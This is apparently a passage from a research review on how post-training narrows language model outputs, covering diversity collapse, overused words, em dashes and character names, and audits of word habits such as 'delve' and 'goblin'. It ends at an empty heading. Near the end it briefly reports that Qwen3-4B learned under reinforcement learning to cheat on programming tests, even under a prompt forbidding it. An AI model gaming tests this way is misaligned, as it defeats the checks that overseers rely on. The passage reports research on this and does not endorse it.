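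When a model's correct answers vary less, sampling many answers and taking the most common one improves its accuracy less. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, largely because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15 points from voting, while Think without reasoning, whose correct answers were half as varied, gained 7.

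Stories and opinions have no correct answer to filter by. More than 97% of the time, the AI judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to stories from the base model. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing or text that ignored the prompt. The judge was also post-trained, though, so it may favour the style that post-training produces.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compare the variety in models' outputs with the variety in their training data and find both good and bad effects. Models write efficient code more often than it appears in the data, but they may also write only positive reviews of books that divided readers. Each of those reviews could score well on its own even if together they misrepresent what readers thought.

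### Conflicting claims about the responsible stage

Earlier studies usually attributed the loss of diversity to a particular training method. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarisation, both between answers to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues report that the same study found no meaningful difference on instruction following. Results from O'Mahony and colleagues in 2024 suggested that the reward step reduced diversity in creative tasks, and later work on stories found the steepest drop with DPO.

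*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning to SFT. As SFT improved the success rate of a single attempt, the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

These findings don't necessarily contradict one another, since the studies used different data, tasks and measures. Even within one model family, the choice of measure can change which stage appears responsible. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four OLMo 32B checkpoints continue human short stories, with five continuations for each opening. They measured variation in style with embeddings designed to ignore content. On this measure, variation among continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT. The largest drop came after DPO, to about 40%, and variation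 stayed roughly at that level after RLVR.

Across continuations of different *New Yorker* stories, however, variance in style fell most with SFT. Relative to human writing, it was 6.0 in the base model, 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after DPO. An unknown part of the first drop comes from the change from plain text to a chat template. The two measurements also describe different failures: writing every story in the same style, and continuing one story the same way every time.

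### Models more varied than their target

The base model's score of 6.0 means that it varied its style far more than the human writers did, so a fall from that level is not necessarily harmful. The SFT model came closest to the human amount of variation. But Li and colleagues found that the model's typical style moved further from that of the human stories over the same stages.

Post-trained models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on programming problems and found that two were too varied before fine-tuning. They divide a model's collision probability by that of people to get a collision ratio, $R$. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates over-dispersion, or more variety than people show. Because computer programs rarely match exactly, the researchers used the average structural similarity of two programs instead of exact matches.

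The four models' ratios on programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.5-4B, had shown mode collapse on opinion surveys, so a model can err in opposite directions on different tasks.

To explain this, the researchers break the expected ratio into parts. If $p$ is the target distribution, $C(p)$ its collision probability and $b$ the average error of the fitted model across repeated training runs, then

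$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance between runs} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}.$$

The variance and the squared error can only raise the ratio. Suppose people choose two answers equally often, and half the training runs produce a 60/40 split while the other half produce 40/60. The errors cancel on average, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. The last term can be negative. For example, if people split 90/10 and an undertrained model splits 50/50, two of the model's answers match 50% of the time, while two people's answers match 82% of the time, so the model is over-dispersed.

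Over-dispersion doesn't overturn the evidence from open lineages, which compares post-trained models with their own base models. But the claim that a model's answers vary less than its base model's is separate from the claim that they vary less than people's, and each needs its own evidence.

### Story arcs and openings

Developers have tried to preserve variety by changing the training objective, but they usually measure it by differences in words or embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) instead examines a story's emotional arc and type of opening. Both became more uniform even with training methods meant to preserve diversity. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that the preference data implicitly favour certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies these preferences.

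If so, a developer could reward varied wording and still get the same story. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures structure more directly, by comparing where a story's turning points occur and how its emotional intensity rises and falls.

Post-training can also reduce the conflict and emotion within a story to below the levels found in human writing. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, Li and colleagues found that about 20% of the sentences by human writers expressed conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% after RLVR. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% after RLVR.

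### Similarity between companies' models

Different models may also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to 25 models, sampling 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

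The researchers' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They report that the plotted answers form two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In the original answers from 43 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even those with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. For example, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can easily score above 0.7. The lowest similarities between different companies' models are therefore about what different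 ideas would produce.

Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a decoding method intended to increase variety, while between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas did. When an AI model labelled each metaphor in the original data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. The answers did concentrate on one idea, although the two groups were mostly an artefact of the picture.

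Neither study shows that people would be more varied. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also tested whether different instructions could increase variety. Excluding answers the labelling model could not classify, the share of metaphors using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% when the prompt asked for a startling poet or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Like the results for verbalized sampling, this suggests that models can produce alternatives they rarely offer by default.

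### Shared data or shared objectives

Jiang and colleagues leave open why models from different companies give similar answers. If shared training data are responsible, models should share particular phrases, and their similarity should increase sharply at SFT and be strongest between a teacher and its students or between students of the same teacher. Training on other models' outputs is common. Even the openly documented OLMo 3 was trained on outputs from models made by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

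Shared training objectives should lead models to express similar ideas in different words. If several base models are slightly more likely to use the river metaphor than alternatives because human writers are, typicality bias could make it dominant in each of them without any exchange of data. Similarity should then keep growing during preference training, even between model families that share no examples or raters.

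The evidence fits both explanations. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Shared text explains this more easily than a shared objective does, though it could also be a stock advertising phrase that both models learned in pretraining. The river metaphor is what one would expect from a shared objective, but the models could also have learned it from a common teacher. Models can also share preference data, and Li and colleagues cite research that traces recurring names and settings in models' stories to such data.

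Researchers could test whether shared data explains the similarity between commercial models by post-training two different base models on separate sets of examples and preferences from unrelated human writers, then measuring how similar the models are after each stage. Shared post-training data could not explain any increase in similarity. If the models became no more alike than the writers were, shared data would become the more likely explanation.

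## Overused words, punctuation and formatting

Models can share stock phrases as easily as ideas, and phrases, single words, dashes and headings are much easier to count than ideas. It is harder to decide how many are too many. Lexical overuse means using a word far more often than it appears in a stated comparison corpus, so every claim of overuse depends on the choice of corpus.

### Measuring overuse

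Researchers usually express word counts as rates per thousand or per million words, then compare a model's rate with a human rate by taking the ratio or the difference. Rare words stand out more in ratios, and common words in differences. If humans use a word once per million words and a model uses it 10 times, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 9. If the rates are 5,000 and 6,000 per million, the ratio is 1.2 but the difference is 1,000.

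Ratios are unstable for rare words, and they are undefined if the comparison corpus never contains the word. A common remedy is to compare smoothed log-odds. If a word occurs $y_1$ times in $n_1$ words of model text and $y_2$ times in $n_2$ words of human text, a simple version is

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_1+a}{n_1-y_1+a} - \log\frac{y_2+a}{n_2-y_2+a},$$

where $a$ is a small constant, such as 0.5, that prevents division by zero. For all but the most common words, the standard error of δ is roughly

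$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1+a}+\frac{1}{y_2+a}},$$

and dividing δ by it gives a $z$-score.

Suppose each corpus has a million words. A word that appears 3 times in the model's text and never in the human text has a δ of 1.95, or sevenfold overuse, but its $z$-score is only 1.3, so the difference could easily be chance. A word that appears 3,000 times in the model's text and 1,500 times in the human text has a δ of only 0.69 but a $z$-score of 22.

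This calculation treats every use of a word as independent, which can badly distort the result. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that the base version of Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times. Counting the share of documents that contain a word avoids this problem.

No formula can correct for an unsuitable comparison corpus. Suppose a model explains research papers and uses "robust" 120 times per million words. With invented figures for two human corpora of a million words each, the results would be:

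| Comparison corpus | Uses of "robust" | Model's rate ÷ human rate | $z$-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 15 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 130 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The model seems to heavily overuse the word when compared with news articles, but it uses the word about as often as scientists do in their abstracts.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Comparing scientific abstracts with earlier ones keeps the genre fixed. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each word, they calculated the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it and the share expected from extending the trend between 2021 and 2022.

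"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and "underscores" 13.8 times as often. Among common words, "potential" had a share of abstracts 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The researchers counted 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the COVID pandemic. The pandemic words were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

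If language models alone caused the rise in the use of "potential", authors must have used one on at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Counting abstracts that contained any of a set of words that had become more common raised this minimum to 13.5%.

The real share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why. Let β now be the share of texts that authors wrote with a model's help, $h$ the share of purely human texts that contain a word, and $m$ the share of model-assisted texts that do. The overall share is then

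$$q = (1-\beta)h + \beta m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{q-h}{m-h}.$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Even if every model-assisted abstract contained the word, at least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67) would have to be model-assisted to produce that gap. Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of words large enough that nearly every model-assisted text should contain at least one. They estimate that authors had used a model in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by the end of 2025.

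Those figures are based on the assumption that human writing would have continued its 2018–2022 trend. That assumption becomes less reliable over time, because people may pick up words from chatbots or avoid them. Published abstracts also can't show how models acquired the words, since authors use many different models and edit the output.

### Grammar and vocabulary before and after tuning

Reinhart and colleagues made a closer comparison by holding the author, topic and genre fixed. They collected 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next.

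The researchers measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as humans did, and agentless passives about half as often. The Instruct versions of Llama 3 shared this dense, noun-heavy style. The Llama 3 base models were much closer to the human rates, and model size made little difference.

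GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models' most overrepresented words included "bananas", "Rambo" and "Deborah", which seem to reflect the subjects of particular texts rather than a general style. Among the Instruct models' words, "continuation" ranked high simply because some replies began by announcing the continuation of the text.

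This is good evidence that Meta's post-training changed how Llama writes. It doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible, and nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for GPT-4o. The base models may also have had an advantage, because they were trained to continue text.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared models with human writing on several dimensions of style, and a Llama 3.1 base model did best overall. Decoding settings also mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode performed very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0.

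Base models are an imperfect substitute for human writers, though. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier research in which base models' news articles had more varied vocabulary but less varied grammar than human-written ones. The paper itself compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from differences between model generations.

### Stock phrases in fiction

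Fiction contains some of the largest ratios. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each of several models write 2,000 stories from Reddit writing prompts. These are some of the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B:

| Word or phrase | Rate relative to human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |

(The researchers removed common words such as "against" and "his" before counting phrases.)

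The numbers for words and phrases are not comparable. Paech and colleagues compared phrases with Reddit stories and books from Project Gutenberg, but single words with a list of general word frequencies. "Shimmered" is more common in stories than in ordinary prose, so some of its excess comes from the genre. The ratio for "Elara" is enormous partly because the name rarely appears in general text. The figure of 1,192 for hearts hammering against ribs is better evidence of a habit, because human fiction is the right comparison.

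Models overused sentence patterns less heavily. Some used "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did, which is within the range that Peng and colleagues found for the Mandarin equivalent.

The study tested whether further training could remove the habits, though it did not compare tuned models with their bases. It used preference pairs in which the first token of an unwanted phrase was the rejected option and a plausible alternative was the preferred one. DPO on these pairs removed 80% to 82% of the unwanted phrases from Gemma's writing, but it also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to between 74% and 91% of its original level, with the largest loss for the longest list of phrases. Another method, designed to leave the scores of all other tokens nearly unchanged, removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and kept at least 95% of the variety.

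### Em dashes and Markdown

Many readers treat the em dash as a sign of machine writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays of about 1,000 words by twelve post-trained models. Most models wrote ten essays on everyday topics without restrictions and ten more after being told to write flowing prose without Markdown.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With Markdown forbidden |
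|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. Its rate reached 14.03 in 5,000-word essays, although that figure comes from only three topics.

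Freeburg also compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using ten essays from each. The em dash rate fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words (four dashes in 8,186 words) in the base model to zero in the Instruct version, and the number of Markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, fell from 28 to 5. If both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would still land in the base model's text about 5% of the time, or more often if they came from the same essay. The Instruct version's zero is better supported, because the two Llama Instruct models in the main experiment wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash.

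Freeburg concludes that the same kind of training can strengthen or weaken a habit. Meta's post-training apparently removed a small tendency to use em dashes, while OpenAI's amplified one. The claim about OpenAI is an inference, because GPT-4.1's base model is private and may already have used em dashes often. Still, the models differ too widely for post-training to have one fixed effect. Developers can also adjust the habit on purpose. Freeburg cites a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had changed how often ChatGPT used em dashes in response to user preferences.

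Freeburg proposes that models learned from Markdown documents to mark boundaries with dashes, and that they keep using em dashes when told not to use Markdown because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this explanation. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 fit less well, because it nearly stopped using em dashes under an instruction that did not mention them. Freeburg attributes such differences to each company's fine-tuning and acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test.

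### An inconclusive comparison of base and tuned models

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that post-training does not cause the familiar AI style. The study covers 13 publicly available models and four small models trained for the experiment. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work and climate change. For each of 24 features, Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in a sample of pretraining text.

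The shifts were large. Averaged over the 13 public models, "in conclusion" appeared at 50 times its baseline rate, bullet points at 31 times and numbered lists at 19 times, while semicolons fell to 3% of theirs. Mahapatra then averaged the 24 ratios for each model and compared four base models with their tuned versions:

| Model | Base | Tuned | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
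| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that RLHF does not worsen the effect.

That conclusion does not follow, because a result can miss significance either when there is no effect or when the test is too weak to find one. To support a claim of no effect, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any effect that would matter. Here the average rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo 2 it became thirteen times as large.

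The test was probably very weak. Mahapatra doesn't name it, but the result for OLMo 2 is close to what a $t$-test across the 24 features would give. Such a test can't detect a change confined to one feature, however large. If one ratio rises by $D$ and the other 23 stay the same, the average change is $D/24$. Its standard error is also $D/24$, so the test statistic is always 1 and the $p$-value is about 0.33.

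OLMo 2, whose base model is public, comes close to this case, because Markdown headers account for more than four-fifths of the tuned model's average. Their ratio was about 2,097, whereas no feature of the base model had a ratio above 99. Post-training therefore made headers at least 21 times as common, the opposite of what happened to Markdown in Llama 3.1 8B.

The ratio of 2,097 is so high because of the comparison corpus. Mahapatra compared OLMo 2 with Dolma, an open pretraining dataset in which headers made up 0.000042% of the text. In The Pile, the baseline for most of the other models, the figure was 0.034%, about 800 times higher. Measured against The Pile, the same tuned model would have a ratio of about 2.6.

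The design limits what the study can show about RLHF in two other ways. The Mistral pair combines a base model from one release with an Instruct model from an earlier one. The study also lacks intermediate checkpoints, so even a test with high statistical power would not separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

Averaging the ratios can also make an odd model look normal, because overuse of some features offsets underuse of others. One of the small models trained for the study had an average of 0.78, close to the ideal of 1, and Mahapatra says it outperformed commercial systems. But it used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the word appeared in its training data, and it never used an ellipsis. It was also far worse at predicting text than the same model without the special training, with a perplexity (the effective number of tokens it was choosing between) of 787 instead of 48.

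As Mahapatra rightly notes, the models wrote essays but the baseline mixed many kinds of document, so features typical of essays would look overused even if a model wrote exactly as people do. This may help explain why the Llama 3.1 8B base model used "delve into" 178 times as often as the baseline. Reinhart and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using matched human texts, and they found a clear difference between base and tuned models.

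### Character names

A character's name is a single choice that a writer could make in thousands of ways, which makes names a convenient test of how narrow a model's habits are. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given pictograms in order. Their main measure was the collision probability, here the chance that two of a model's characters share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ named characters, this is

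$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The measure needs no list of suspicious names.

With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%, and a model's most common name belonged to more than a fifth of its characters. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. The other models ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The most common name was Tiber for Gemma 3 27B, Elias for Ministral 3 14B and Elara for Qwen 3.6 35B. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not help.

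The favourites are not simply popular names. In French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters but only 0.7% of births in the civil registry. Novelists don't name characters the way parents name children, however, and the study has no comparison with human fiction. Nor does it compare tuned models with matched base models, so it can't show how much of the concentration comes from post-training. (The researchers do cite work that traced Elias in one open model to stories in its post-training data.)

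When the prompt banned a model's 20 most common names, the model repeated other names instead. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times. Another version of Gemma, which had been trained with the method of Paech and colleagues to avoid overused words, repeated Fitzwilliam. Similarly, when GPT-4o was told not to pick 42, a different number became its most frequent choice.

Banning names removed most of the concentration and moved some of it to new names, according to figures from Mozo Quesada and colleagues, although they describe the effect as displacement without removal. The collision probability due to the old favourites fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while that due to new names rose to 1.4%, so the total fell by more than three-quarters. The names also became less natural. The share of English names that appear in the US registry dropped from 52% to 20%, and the equivalent share in German from 43% to 9%.

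The ban backfired for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It had rarely named its characters before, but under the ban it began to do so and repeatedly used Zorvath (78 times) and Zephyrine (73 times). Its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

It worked better to have the model write the story with placeholders first, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program then picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This reduced the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.8% without banning any name. Rejecting sets that contained a name the model had already used too often reduced it further, to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the registry.

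## Tracing a word habit to its cause

Counts of "delves" or "Elara" can show that a model has a word habit, but not what caused it. To show that post-training caused the habit, researchers need evidence from reward scores, raters' choices or training examples that training favoured the word. They also need to retrain the model without that influence and check whether the habit weakens.

Four investigations have each gathered part of this evidence:

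| Habit | Rewards or raters' choices | Training data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" and similar words | People chose between pairs of abstracts | Not public | None |
| "Goblin" | OpenAI audited its own reward | OpenAI searched its own SFT data | None reported |
| "Elias" the lighthouse keeper | None | Researchers counted stories at each stage | None |
| Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness | Reward models scored edited pairs | Researchers compared chosen and rejected answers | Reward models only |

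### "Delve": looking for alternative causes

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, such as a new disease. They kept the 21 words that GPT-3.5 also used significantly more often than people did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts, and at most 3.2 times per million in human-written PubMed abstracts, preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia.

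Ordinary pretraining text is therefore unlikely to explain the habit, although outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI trained on. Another theory was that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word might be more common. The researchers found no sign of this in a corpus of national varieties of English, but most of its samples contain only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word's frequency well.

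The habit also changed from one OpenAI model to another. In abstracts by GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have deliberately corrected the overuse of "delves", or its raters may have grown tired of the word.

To test whether post-training contributed, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using an entropy score that is lower for more predictable text. The base model gave human abstracts and GPT-3.5's abstracts almost the same score, 1.616 and 1.633. The chat model gave them 1.051 and 0.886, so post-training had made the machine-written abstracts especially predictable. This is consistent with a learned preference for words like "delve", but the two sets of abstracts also differed in grammar and sentence structure. The chat model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate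 their effects.

### "Delve": asking people to choose

If raters slightly prefer texts containing certain words, RLHF could turn that preference into a habit. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 people in India, who chose between two GPT-3.5 versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings of these pairs remained.

The participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the version with the words. The researchers split the pairs only after noticing how often "delve" came first, so the split is exploratory. They suspect that some participants already recognised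 the word as a sign of AI writing. Forcing GPT-3.5 to use particular words may also have made those abstracts worse.

With 607 ratings, the study was also too small to reliably detect a preference of two or three percentage points, because the standard error is about two points.

Juzek and Ward (2025) designed a better test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts and compared word frequencies. The Instruct model used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real continuations.

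The researchers then had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of these words it contained. This time, they did not force any of the words into the text. They discarded versions with the best-known AI words, including "delve", and selected 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores.

Of the 400 participants recruited, 90% were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Across 4,039 usable ratings, participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01).

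The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treats the ratings as independent although they concern only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but the test they report compares the average preference with zero, not with 50%. The standard error in that model is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split (p ≈ 0.13).

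If the preference is real, the optimum at β = 0.1 would make the version with more suspect words about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other, because a small difference in reward multiplies the odds of a response. That is far less than the 29-fold increase for "underscore". The preference went the other way for "nuanced", which had the largest relative increase of any word. Participants chose the higher-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

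The participants also differed from the raters who help train commercial models. They earned about $15 an hour and judged only scientific abstracts, while company raters judge many kinds of answers, often for low pay and under time pressure. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters may treat certain words as a shortcut for quality. If so, the 2025 study may have removed the people most likely to show the effect, since it excluded 158 participants for failing attention checks and others for answering too fast. Companies rarely publish their raters' choices, so outsiders can't check how closely the study matched commercial rating.

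A further assumption is that the differences between Llama's base and Instruct versions come mainly from preference training. Juzek and Ward defend it by noting that SFT was not known to cause overuse. Newer evidence shows that it can. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes asking each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. (Part of the initial rise may come from the model learning to answer the question at all.)

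### "Goblin": an audit inside OpenAI

OpenAI could directly examine the training that Juzek and Ward had to imitate. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked the model's verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and gremlins 52% more often. An even bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

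Most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses contained the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

The Nerdy system prompt could explain this concentration without any effect from training. It asked for a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world, which could elicit goblins even from a model that had never been rewarded for them. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

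The company didn't publish the size of the difference. Comparing outputs for the same task controls for subject but not style, so answers with goblins may have scored higher because they also contained more jokes. Deleting the goblin from each answer and scoring the answer again would show whether the goblin itself raised the score.

OpenAI explains the growth of the habit as a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence for them is uneven:

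1. **Training rewards a playful style.** OpenAI designed the reward to do this, so the step requires no inference.
2. **Some rewarded outputs contain the tic.** The audit measured this.
3. **The tic becomes more common in the model's training outputs.** OpenAI measured a rise in mentions during training. It inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the rise, which is plausible given the audit.
4. **Developers reuse those outputs as SFT data.** A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI gave no count and did not say how many of these examples came from earlier models' training outputs.
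5. **The next model produces the tic more readily.** Creature mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without the creature examples, so the effect of the reused data is an inference.

The loop explanation also has to account for goblins appearing in ordinary conversations. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Transfer from the Nerdy training would produce this pattern, but so would any other part of training that made creature words more likely everywhere.

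OpenAI's remedies don't establish what caused the habit. GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but OpenAI didn't retrain the model, so the drop shows the effect of the prompt. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the habit disappears, either change could be responsible. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding product, Codex.

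The search also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but OpenAI judged most uses of "frog" legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the text needs to communicate. A filter that deletes every example that mentions an animal would also remove answers about real frogs.

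### Testing how goblins spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always mentioned goblins, with a single system prompt in each training run, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under different ones.

| Training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
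|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a persona can therefore remain almost entirely confined to that persona. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt. The habit was largely confined to that prompt too, with a rate of goblin mentions 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

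The outcome changed in the last row, where models that had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt mentioned them nearly everywhere after the persona training. If creature words had entered OpenAI's general SFT data, as the company's search suggests, the same thing could have happened to GPT-5.5. However, every training example in the experiment contained a goblin, which was surely not true of OpenAI's data.

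The method of training may matter too. These goblin experiments used SFT, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose test it could cheat. The model learned to cheat about half the time under a prompt describing an expert programmer. It also cheated 42% to 55% of the time under three other prompts, one of which forbade cheating. Reinforcement learning can evidently spread a habit well beyond the training prompt, though a programmer prompt is less distinctive than a nerdy persona.

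The researchers also reduced the spread of goblin mentions to other prompts by repeating the "helpful assistant" training with a KL penalty, which kept the model's behaviour without a system prompt close to what it had been before. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while those under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. This is causal evidence that the spread depended on changes to the model's default behaviour, because the two runs differed only in the penalty.

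### "Elias": a habit that is rare in the data

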